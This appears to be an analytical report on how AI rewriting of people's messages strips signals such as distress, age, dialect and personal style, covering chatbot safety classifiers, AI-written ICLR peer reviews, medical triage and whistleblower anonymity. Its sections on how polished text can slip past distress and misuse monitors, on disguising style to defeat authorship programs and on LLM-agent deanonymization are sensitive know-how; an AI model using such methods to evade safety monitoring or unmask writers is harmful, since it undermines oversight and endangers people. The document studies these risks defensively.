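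Personal connections could also matter more. Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead?* (2026) describes Kessler's argument that when price alone can't decide who gets something scarce, people rely on other signals, such as a graduate's recommendation of a university applicant. The recommendation is a costly signal in Spence's sense if the graduate risks embarrassment by recommending someone unsuitable. But applicants need to know someone who can recommend them, and Dan may know nobody at the warehouse.

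Cowgill and colleagues also suggest that employers who stop trusting letters might judge applicants by demographic characteristics instead. Some employers did this after many US states and cities passed "ban the box" laws, which stopped them from asking about criminal records on application forms. An employer might likewise judge Dan by his name or address.

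## AI systems and human overseers that act on what people write

An employer who no longer trusts cover letters can interview applicants, but a company whose chatbot has a billion users can't interview them all. Instead, it uses programs to judge whether someone may be suicidal, under 18 or planning harm, and depends on people to rate the model's answers and report its mistakes. AI rewriting could weaken all of these checks, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on ordinary messages polished by AI. For now, the likely effects can only be inferred from what the companies say their systems use. The closest measurement comes from scientific peer review, where AI has written or edited many of the reports that senior researchers rely on.

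### Signs of distress

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). When the system detects signs of acute distress, it passes some conversations to a reasoning model that applies OpenAI's safety guidelines more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to notice subtle cues that build up over a conversation, as its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model, over conversations with its chatbot Claude. If the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, the website shows a banner with details of helplines.

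Polishing would probably leave explicit statements of distress intact, and chatbots handle those best. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, where the user's situation emerged gradually. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an audit of five models, found that several were generally reliable when people disclosed a crisis explicitly, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly.

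*Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with a therapy chatbot, and its instructions for an AI judge stressed that people may express suicidal thoughts indirectly or tentatively. These are the signs that rewriting is most likely to weaken. An assistant that changed "idk, sometimes i think everyone would manage fine" to "I sometimes feel that others would cope well without me" would keep the thought but make it sound considered and calm. OpenAI has said that when its filters fail to block something they should, it is usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. A calmer message would presumably make that mistake more likely, though no one has measured by how much.

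People seldom polish what they type to a chatbot, which limits the danger that it will miss their distress. Someone who wants a more professional letter pastes in a draft, so the chatbot still receives "im just so tired of this" and could ask how they are before it deletes the line. Distress is easier to miss when another program, such as a dictation tool that tidies speech or a complaint form with a button for improving the text, edits the words first.

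### Estimating a user's age

Rewriting should make little difference to ChatGPT's age estimates. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists as signals the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's announcement of the system adds the user's stated age. Neither list includes writing style, though both may be incomplete. If a 14-year-old used AI to rewrite a homework question, the listed signals would stay much the same, including the topic and the time of day.

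Anthropic requires users to be 18 or over, and its classifiers flag anyone who mentions being younger. The company is also developing a classifier for subtler conversational signs of age, which rewriting could affect more than explicit mentions. In Sourati and colleagues' experiments, rewriting made programs overestimate writers' ages, but those programs weren't built to detect children in chats, so the result is only a hint that rewriting could make underage users harder to detect.

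If the same bias did appear in chats, it would lead ChatGPT to treat some teenagers as adults, which is harder to correct than the reverse. An adult wrongly treated as a teenager gets an email and can prove their age with a selfie or identity document, but a teenager wrongly treated as an adult gets no such prompt and may not want to report the error.

### Monitoring for misuse

A request that looks ordinary can take on a different meaning if the user has shown signs of wanting to hurt someone earlier in the conversation. OpenAI therefore trains ChatGPT to judge requests in the context of the whole conversation. In rare, serious cases, a model also writes a short note about what happened, and ChatGPT can use that note in later conversations for a limited time.

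Rewriting usually keeps what a person asks for, so it would mostly remove evidence of why they are asking. An overseer could miss a warning if an assistant deletes a user's rage at a former colleague, or raise a false alarm if it deletes the rambling explanation that shows a worried parent wants to know which household chemicals to lock away. Either deletion should matter less to a system that considers the whole conversation than to one that judges each message separately.

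OpenAI reports that its changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates. The published results also don't separate polished messages from unpolished ones, so they can't show how much the system depends on a user's wording.

### Ratings and reports from people

Anthropic trains Claude partly on people's feedback about how it should act. It also tests new models on conversations users shared through a feedback button, including some in which an older model responded badly to someone in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected the course of such conversations 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. These conversations are useful partly because they include the unclear and understated messages that real users write. If more users polished their messages, the tests would include fewer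 like these.

A click on a thumbs-down button means the same thing whether or not the user writes with AI. A written complaint can also show how much the mistake mattered, and if an assistant made every complaint courteous, staff would find it harder to tell an irritating error from a frightening one. The loss would be greater if a rater pasted two answers into a chatbot and submitted its choice, because the company would then be training its model on another model's preferences while believing they were human.

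No one has published measurements of any of this, but conference organisers face a similar problem when some of the experts they ask to review research hand the job to AI.

### Peer reviews at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. Reviewers score each paper and describe its strengths and weaknesses, and senior researchers called area chairs oversee the reviewers. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used his company's detector to sort the reviews for the 2026 conference by how much AI had contributed. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, not counting those AI had only edited. It found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

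Abdulhai and colleagues then compared about 18,000 of these reviews in pairs. Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, and the detector had classed one as entirely human and the other as entirely generated. Without the pairing, generated reviews might have given higher scores only because they covered better papers.

The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The paper's abstract describes this 0.3-point difference as a full point, but 0.3 is probably right, because Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives almost the same averages from Emi's analysis, 4.4 and 4.1.

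The two groups also judged papers by different criteria, which GPT-4o identified from the text.

| Criterion | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | Human reviewers 32% more likely to mention it |
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human reviewers 58% more likely to mention it |
| Relevance | Human reviewers 32% more likely to mention it |
| Scalability | Generated reviews 84% more likely to mention it |
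| Reproducibility | Generated reviews 136% more likely to mention it |

These differences are relative, and some of the underlying rates are low. For example, only 17% of the human reviews praised a paper's clarity. According to the abstract, generated reviews also gave less weight to significance, which seems to refer to relevance. An area chair with several generated reviews might learn a good deal about whether others could repeat the experiments but less about whether the experiments are worth repeating.

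Pairing removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who let AI write their reviews may be busier or less expert than those who don't, and perhaps more lenient. Experiments in which researchers generated the reviews themselves avoid this problem and don't need a detector. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), scores from Llama and Qwen models were inflated and hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers, while GPT-5's scores showed about half the gap that human scores did. An area chair who knew that a review was generated could subtract 0.3 points, but no correction could separate good papers from bad ones that received the same score.

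*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that model-written reviews of 300 ICLR papers more often criticized missing comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviewers focused more on computing costs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' perspectives varied less than human reviewers' did.

### How many of the reviews were only polished

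The detector rarely misclassifies purely human text as AI text. When Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully generated. Separating a generated review from a polished one is harder, and the distinction matters because ICLR allowed polishing. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but ICLR itself stated that reviewers could use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers used detectors only to pick out reviews for area chairs to check.

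In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had AI models polish reviews that people wrote in or before 2017. Pangram, the detector made by Emi's company, labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written. Abdulhai and colleagues put the share of ICLR reviews edited or partly written by AI at 39%, or nearly 30,000. An error rate of 3.1% on that many reviews would produce about 900 false labels, or only about one of the 21 percentage points.

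The models in this test were given only the review and told to preserve its content. Real reviewers may take less care when they use AI to polish a review. Saha and colleagues found that if a reviewer also uploads the paper, or doesn't give that instruction, the model may add its own points, and the detector labels the result as AI-written significantly more often. They conclude that the 21% probably includes reviews that people contributed to.

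A peer review's claims may show better than its wording whether AI generated the review or only polished it. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a detector that also compares each review's claims with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper. It relies on the tendency of different models to make the same points, while people make more unusual ones.

The difference between human and generated reviews is best treated as an upper limit on how much polishing changes scores and criteria. A reviewer who polishes a finished draft has already decided what to criticise, and an assistant that receives only the text can't change the score. When Duarte and colleagues had models refine human reviews without altering any judgements, the reviewers' claims survived well enough that the detector mistook fewer than 3.5% of the refined reviews for generated ones. The limit is approximate.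 If some of the supposedly generated reviews in the pairs were really polished, full generation has a larger effect than the difference measured in the pairs.

Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review. Emi argued that reviewers must be handing over their judgement to the AI, since rewording an opinion shouldn't change the score. This is plausible, but scores may also have risen because lenient or hurried reviewers use more AI.

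The upper limit applies to scores and criteria, but polishing could harm other signals as much as generation does. A reviewer who writes "i may be missing something in section 4, this isnt really my area" tells the area chair how far to trust the criticism, and that information is lost if AI changes the sentence to "Section 4 would benefit from further clarification." Length used to be a sign of a careful review, but the fully generated reviews were longer than the human ones. According to Plagiarism Today, AI-edited reviews were about as long as those people wrote alone, so polishing may preserve that signal.

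### Rewriting that the user may not see

Some services use a language model to rephrase each request before it reaches the main model, and the user may never see the new wording. *DialectGen* (2025) tested this kind of rephrasing with image generators, which often misunderstand words from regional varieties of English. Rephrasing improved the performance of one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by at most 6.8%.

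The rephrasing failed either by leaving an unfamiliar word unexplained or by adding details the user hadn't given. When a user asked for "a photo of the matha", which means a monastery in Indian English, the rephrasing kept the word and the generator still couldn't interpret it. Another short request was rephrased as "two happy children opening traditional red envelopes for Chinese New Year". The user had described a simple scene, but the added festival made the generator more likely to include fireworks, lion dances and large crowds.

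The notes that ChatGPT's safety system keeps between conversations are also a kind of hidden rewriting, because a later conversation gets a model's account of what the user wrote. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The company designed them to record facts, so they may leave out how frightened or hesitant a person sounded. Without them, though, the later conversation might start with no knowledge of the earlier one.

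An agent that writes on a person's behalf can remove even more. Suppose Dan tells an AI agent to "sort the boiler, ive had enough", and the agent contacts the letting agency, whose software ranks repairs by urgency. Dan hasn't drafted a message, so the software can take into account that a child has been without hot water for nine days only if the agent has that information and chooses to include it. If the agent sends equally firm messages for every tenant, their firmness won't help the agency decide whose boiler to fix first. This argument is inferred from how such systems work and would need testing with real agents and repair queues.

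### Hesitation, urgency and ambiguity

Emotional wording can mislead a reader about urgency, but the way someone writes can also help a reader interpret what they say. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tests this in a medical setting. A simulated patient describes symptoms in a particular style, such as exaggerating them or playing them down, and a model judges how urgent the case is. The style doesn't affect the true urgency, but a report of the "worst pain ever" is stronger evidence of urgency from an accurate patient than from one who exaggerates everything.

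An invented example shows what readers could lose when the style is removed. A nurse helpline receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent. Half of the urgent patients write plainly and half exaggerate, and the same is true of the other patients. Among plain writers, 60% of urgent patients and 2% of the others report the worst pain of their lives. Among exaggerators, 90% of urgent patients and 50% of the others do. Suppose an assistant keeps each patient's statement about pain but rewrites all the messages in the same calm tone.

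| Patients reporting the worst pain | Number | Share who are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain writers, original messages | 39 | 77% |
| Exaggerators, original messages | 270 | 17% |
| Everyone, rewritten messages | 309 | 24% |

If the nurses have time to call back 39 people, they can reach 30 urgent patients by choosing the plain writers. After AI rewriting, they have to choose from all 309 and would reach about nine urgent patients.

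This assumes that the reader can use the style, but the models that Samanta and colleagues tested weren't good at it. The larger ones were better at recognising how a patient communicated but couldn't reliably use this to judge urgency accurately. They tended to rate moderately urgent cases too close to one extreme or the other. All seven models were older and had up to 70 billion parameters, so current systems may do better.

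A model that can't use emotional wording well might give better answers without it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten doctors and five models judged whether patients could look after themselves, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote some of the patients' messages, adding either a few intensifiers such as "really" or a few hedges such as "maybe". In one message, "Should I be worried?!" became "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

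As a decision-maker, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more than individual doctors did. Adding intensifiers lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Some of the changes might have altered the medical meaning, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same. In those cases, changes of tone and gender lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen 2.5, while the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8.

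The experiment directly tests how small AI rewrites affect an AI reader, although it added emotion and doubt, which polishing usually removes. Gourabathina and colleagues found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and even more often when the wording changed. If an AI assistant deleted "really" from a patient's message, the patient might therefore get more consistent advice. But the models' accuracy also fell when only the patient's stated gender changed, so any rewording, including polishing, may make their advice less reliable.

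The right response to an unclear request may be a question, but rewriting can hide the need for one. Anthropic notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous, and its longer tests check whether Claude asks for clarification. A hidden layer that turned "can you deal with the thing from tuesday" into a clear instruction would have to guess which thing the user meant. The main model would then receive a clear request and have no reason to ask.

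### When polishing gets the user a better answer

Several experiments suggest that people who write untidily get worse answers from AI, which gives them a good reason to polish their messages. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to test questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by up to 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning switched off. A real habit, such as Dan's missing apostrophes, may do less harm than random wrong letters.

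Dialect can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. With Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5–16 points on one test and 7–20 on another. Starting with correct answers exaggerates the fall, since accuracy on those questions can't rise, but average accuracy also fell across all the questions.

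*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on 190,911 variants of real users' requests for writing help, which differed in fluency. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request. Someone who asks for a cover letter in halting English may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent applicant with the same experience, and polishing the request first could narrow that gap.

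These experiments compare clean text with text that researchers made worse, so they don't show that an assistant can undo the damage. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that casual spoken phrasing lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model and test, and that repairing the text afterwards didn't recover the cases it had harmed. It also found that filler words alone could lower accuracy for most of the models it tested, whereas *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found them largely harmless.

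Some repairs should still be more dependable than others. Changing "thats" to "that's" restores what the writer meant and requires little understanding of the message. But an assistant has to understand a sentence written in Singaporean English before rephrasing it, and if it understands the sentence, the same model could probably have answered the original question.

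## Which signals should be kept, and how to keep them

Polishing can get people better answers, so an assistant that kept every quirk of a draft would harm some of the people who use it. Anyone who wants assistants to keep a signal therefore needs an argument for that particular signal and reader. Suppose the signal is Dan's tiredness and the reader is the letting agency that decides whose boiler to repair first. The argument then needs four premises:

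- The signal is accurate, so tenants who write like this usually are exhausted.
- The reader uses it for a legitimate end, such as sending the plumber first to the household that is coping worst.
- The reader has no better evidence.
- The writer has no stronger claim to withhold it.

If all four are true, an assistant that removes the signal does harm. If any is false, the loss may not matter, or the writer may gain from it. It's doubtful that all four are true in Dan's case, because the agency could ring him and ask.

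### Dialect and biased readers

A signal can be accurate about one thing while readers use it to judge another. A tenant's dialect is good evidence of where he grew up but not of whether he will pay the rent, yet AI models seem to treat dialect as evidence of character. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several regions of the world on African American Vernacular English. Nine showed more negative associations with it in a scenario about a neighbour, and all ten did in one about a roommate. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in models' decisions as well as their word associations. In 18 of the 20 comparisons where a larger and a smaller model differed significantly in their associations with dialect text, the larger one was more biased.

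An assistant that turns dialect into standard English hides this cue from a biased reader. It may also help people who come across worse in writing than they should. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unsure, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Some of the first group were presumably sure of their opinions but expressed them badly, while others were unsure and the AI hid it. Readers' impressions became less accurate overall. But nearly all these writers probably spoke English as a first language, and the trade-off may be better for people writing in a second language, as the hiring experiment with applicants from abroad suggested.

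This protection requires dialect writers to give up their own way of writing, while the biased reader changes nothing. They may also have to edit AI drafts more if they want to sound like themselves. Baumler and colleagues noticed participants changing AI drafts to British spelling and adding religious language to eulogies, and suggest that some groups may need to edit more than others. It would be fairer to make organisations test AI readers for dialect bias before using them. No current guidelines for deploying models require such tests, according to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*.

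### Writers who need to hide

Some writers have good reason to remove even an accurate signal. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) uses its title to mean changing one's writing style to mislead programs that identify authors. In the paper's example, Alice publishes an anonymous letter about harassment and unpaid overtime at Bob's company. She hides her internet address, but Bob has reports and emails by each of his 100 or so employees. Given 6,500 words by each employee, a program could identify Alice as the writer with over 90% probability.

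Alice's style is accurate evidence, and Bob may have no better evidence, but he wants to use it to punish her. A journalist might use the same evidence to check that the letter is genuine. Alice can't publish one version for the journalist and another for Bob, so the premise about legitimate ends has to cover everyone who might read the text.

Brennan and colleagues asked 45 people with no training to describe their neighbourhood while disguising their style, and then to describe their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Disguise reduced the accuracy of programs that identify authors from as much as 95% to about the level of guessing. The programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy.

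These figures exaggerate the effect of disguise, because the programs were highly accurate on people's existing essays and reports, where the subject matter could reveal the writer. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) added a control group, who wrote about their neighbourhood without disguising their writing. With ten candidates, a program identified about 40% of the control group's essays and 20% of the disguised ones, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people, but at 20% accuracy, an employer who acted on the program's answer would still accuse the wrong person four times out of five.

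Software can also help hide a writer's identity. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, built a rewriting tool for whistleblowers. The user helps rate how risky each term is, the tool removes the risky terms or makes them vaguer, and a language model paraphrases the result in a neutral style. In a test with 62 film reviewers, a program's accuracy at naming the author fell from 98.8% to 31.2%, still well above the less than 2% expected from random guessing.

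The facts in a whistleblower's report can also identify her. Staufer and colleagues imagine an employee who saw her manager pour a toxin into a sink. In one version of her report, she names the manager, the date and the room. In another, she names nobody but writes that it happened "after our group meeting", which narrows the possible writers to the five people in that group, or to her alone if only she stayed behind. In a third, she writes that somebody poured a liquid into a "recepticle" on some date. That version is nearly useless to an investigator, and the misspelling could still identify her. An ordinary assistant would correct the spelling but probably keep the mention of the meeting.

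AI has made such details more dangerous. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent summaries of facts about 338 users of the forum Hacker News, such as their interests and careers, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of at most $4 per person. It worked from the summaries, so rewriting the users' posts in a different style would have given them little protection. These users were easier to find than most because all of them had once linked their accounts to their real names. But Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that text can still identify people after the obvious identifiers are removed.

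Alice might therefore polish her letter, see that it no longer sounds like her, and feel safer than she is. If she used an online chatbot, the company that runs it would also have her draft. The replication study calls online translation an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower whose government or employer monitors internet traffic, and the same must be true of online rewriting. She would be better off with a program on her own computer that pointed out what in her writing could identify her. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that offers such advice, though mainly about style.

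### Inferences the writer never agreed to

A patient who emails a clinic to move an appointment probably doesn't expect a program to check her use of pronouns for signs of depression, and sending the email hardly means she consents to every conclusion a reader could draw from it.

Whether a patient has a strong claim to withhold the signal depends on what the clinic does with it and whether she knows. People have always read each other's tone, and nobody needs permission to notice that a friend sounds low. But a person who notices will probably say something, and the friend can tell him he's wrong. A program can check every patient's messages, store its conclusions and pass them to an insurer without any patient finding out.

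A writer's use of an assistant is weak evidence of whether she wanted to hide her despair. She chose to hide it if she asked the assistant to make her sound fine, but not if she asked it to fix her spelling.

The table applies the four premises to three writers.

| | Whistleblower | Patient writing to a clinic | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Habits of style | Tone and hesitation | Care taken over the letter |
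| Accurate? | Often | Weakly, in a single message | Less than before AI |
| Legitimate use? | For a journalist, but not for a vengeful employer | Yes, if it guides care | Yes |
| Better evidence? | Documents and follow-up questions | Direct questions, if the patient answers them frankly | Interviews and samples of work |
| Stronger claim to withhold? | Yes | Sometimes | Weak for effort, strong for dialect or first language |

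The case for preserving signals is strongest for the patient, because she and the clinic mostly want the same thing and she could die if the clinic misses a warning. It is weakest for the whistleblower, because one hostile reader is enough to ruin her. The applicant falls in between. An employer may fairly want to know how much care he took, but it can pay for better evidence, and it has no right to learn his first language from the way he uses prepositions.

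### Warning the writer

The easiest way to try to protect a signal worth keeping is to warn writers that they may lose it, but warnings did not reliably change what writers did when Röttger and colleagues tested them on 669 new writers. Most of the writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before they edited the AI paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. Some read that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, some read that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some read about all four effects. Without a warning, people edited the AI text 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. No version of the pop-up reliably changed either rate.

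The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept these changes. That is convincing if ignorance means not knowing that AI often exaggerates. But a writer who knows this still can't tell whether it has exaggerated this time. A more useful warning would be, for example, that readers will probably place her at 85 on a scale where she placed herself at 75.

Such a warning would often be wrong with current tools. For their next experiment, Röttger and colleagues trained a program to predict where readers would place a paragraph's writer on this scale. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.2 points, compared with the average exaggeration of 7.4 points they were trying to correct. Warnings, whether vague or precise, require very little from the company and leave the writer to do all the work.

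### Changing what the model writes

In that experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to prevent the model from exaggerating. They had it write from bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration before. They first added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's position. Exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that chance could explain. Requests to preserve an author's voice have had similarly limited effects on style.

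The other method worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and two programs trained on ratings from the main study helped to pick one. The first program predicted how strongly readers would think each candidate agreed with the proposal, from 0 to 100. The second used the bullet points to predict how readers would have rated the writer's own paragraph. The researchers then calculated, for each candidate,

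d = |candidate's rating − 50| − |own paragraph's rating − 50|

The difference d is the candidate's score minus the score the writer's own paragraph would get. It is positive if the candidate sounds more extreme than the writer and negative if it sounds more moderate. The researchers calculated each candidate's penalty by multiplying the size of d by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming more extreme. They then chose the candidate with the lowest penalty. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70 and three candidates score 82, 73 and 66. Their penalties are 8.3, 2.1 and 1.8, so the writer gets the paragraph that scores 66, even though 73 is closer to 70.

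This method cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

### Why wanted and unwanted changes come together

Writers probably liked these paragraphs less because the method also reduced changes they wanted. The table shows how much the method reduced AI's effect on several impressions, and how closely readers' ratings of each quality correlated with their ratings of extremity.

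| AI makes the writer seem | Correlation with seeming extreme | Reduction in AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| More extreme | – | 54.6% |
| More confident | 0.60 | 27.3% |
| Clearer | 0.52 | 26.9% |
| More knowledgeable | 0.28 | 16.7% |

The more closely a quality correlated with extremity, the more of AI's effect on it disappeared. This makes sense if the same words create several impressions at once. Suppose Dan writes "i think the rent rise is maybe a bit much" and an assistant changes it to "The rent rise is excessive." The edit makes him seem clearer, surer and more extreme. Keeping "I think" and "maybe" would prevent all three changes.

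Developers may still be able to separate these effects. A correlation of 0.52 means that clarity and extremity share only about a quarter of their variation, so many paragraphs are clear without being extreme. The programs chose candidates by position alone, without scoring clarity. Scoring candidates for both position and clarity might preserve more of what writers like. Asking the model for several candidates at once may also have produced weaker paragraphs. The researchers could have checked this by giving some writers a candidate chosen at random.

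For now, a more faithful text is somewhat less polished, and a company whose assistant produces it loses some of its appeal to users. Röttger and colleagues warn that developers will have little incentive to accept this tradeoff. Many of the people who would benefit are readers like Mr Hale, who aren't the assistant's customers.

### Lighter edits and a limit on change

Users can avoid much of the loss by asking for lighter edits. Malik and Awan found that correcting grammar removes far less evidence of who wrote a text than a full AI rewrite does. Fluent writers give up little by settling for corrections, but people with halting English, who need more help, would still sound halting. Even a light edit removes spelling mistakes that might interest a doctor.

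Malik and Awan also suggest a "fingerprint budget", which would let users decide how much of their style to keep. Dan could keep most of his when he writes to his sister, and Alice could keep none of hers. They haven't built one. Nobody could calculate their Idiolect Erasure Rate for a single letter, so an assistant would need a substitute, such as the letter's similarity to the user's earlier writing, and would have to store that writing.

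A rewrite could also stay within a limit on style changes and still lose the most important signal. Dan's polished letter might keep his short sentences and his "honestly" but leave out that he is tired.

### Interfaces that keep the writer involved

Another approach is to change how the assistant offers help. For *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon built an editor that suggests one sentence at a time, only when the writer asks, and shows it in grey until the writer accepts it. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a project proposal with plain suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a style coach called Emma. For half of the participants, the suggestions imitated a sample of their earlier writing.

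Participants rated how much each text felt like their own on a 7-point scale. The rating was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of this may be due to the tasks, since people might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email regardless of who writes it. Imitating the writer's style raised the rating by 0.43 points, and this result is more reliable because the researchers assigned the imitation at random. The experiment can't show whether the grey text or the short suggestions helped, because everyone who had AI help got both.

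A text that feels like the writer's own isn't necessarily more informative to a reader. When the suggestions imitated their style, people accepted more of them, and the share of AI text in their drafts rose by about five percentage points. Imitation might make Dan recognisable to his sister but mislead her about his mood. An assistant that had learned from his calm messages might write one that sounded calm and convincingly like him on a night when he was desperate.

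Imitating a user's style reduces their privacy, because the assistant needs samples of their past writing, and an impostor could use the resulting style profile. Zhang and colleagues say that companies should ask permission, collect as little data as possible and let users delete it. They also propose a "Hold My Voice" setting for texts where style matters most, but haven't tested it.

### Sending the original as well

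Attaching the original draft to the rewritten message keeps all the signals in the draft. Clinic staff could read the polished email first and open the draft if something seemed wrong, though a very smooth email might give them no reason to look. Sending both also gives the reader up to twice as much to read and removes any protection that polishing offered the writer.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models judged African American Vernacular English more harshly when they compared it directly with standard English. A recruiter's AI system would make much the same comparison if it received a dialect draft with its polished version, so an applicant who sent both might do worse than one who sent either alone.

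Writers can avoid most of these problems by keeping their drafts and deciding later whether to show them. Dan's draft might still help him in court, and keeping it takes almost no effort as long as the assistant doesn't overwrite it.

### Labels

A label such as "AI-assisted" warns readers not to rely on a message's style, but as Malik and Awan point out, it doesn't show whether the message still reflects its author. More detail doesn't necessarily help. In the disclosure experiment in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, readers learned that a certain percentage of a text "was generated or edited by AI". Dan's letter to Mr Hale might get the same percentage as a letter whose facts a chatbot made up. It would be more useful to state what the writer asked for, such as "AI corrected the spelling" or "AI changed the tone".

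Readers' sense of a writer's transparency is a poor substitute for a label disclosing AI use. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that richer prompts made AI-altered posts seem more trustworthy and transparent, but also made the alteration easier to spot. A post can seem more transparent because of its prompt, even if its author hasn't disclosed using AI.

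Labels that disclose AI use hurt honest writers most. Readers tend to trust a text less if they think AI wrote it, so as long as they can't check how much AI was used, someone who admits to a light edit may do worse than someone who hides a heavy one.

### Asking instead of inferring

The letting agency's repair form could ask whether a child has no hot water, so the agency wouldn't have to infer it from Dan's broken sentences. His answer would survive polishing, and he would decide how much to reveal. Asking directly also reduces the influence of dialect on the result. Most of the extra work would fall to the agency, where someone has to write the questions, read the answers and sometimes phone the tenant. An employer who replaces cover letters with samples of work takes on a similar burden, and should probably pay applicants for longer samples. A journalist can question Alice through an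 anonymous channel without analysing her prose.

People can exaggerate their answers. If ticking "urgent" brings the plumber sooner, many tenants will tick it even when the problem isn't urgent. Questions with checkable answers, such as how many days the boiler has been off and who lives in the flat, are harder to abuse.

Asking works least well in the clinic, where a patient may say she is fine when she isn't, or may not know that anything is wrong. Even weak incidental signals could help there. The clinic could explain what it looks for and ask patients once whether it may see their unpolished drafts. Some who refuse will be the patients it most needs to hear from, so it would still have to ask them how they are.
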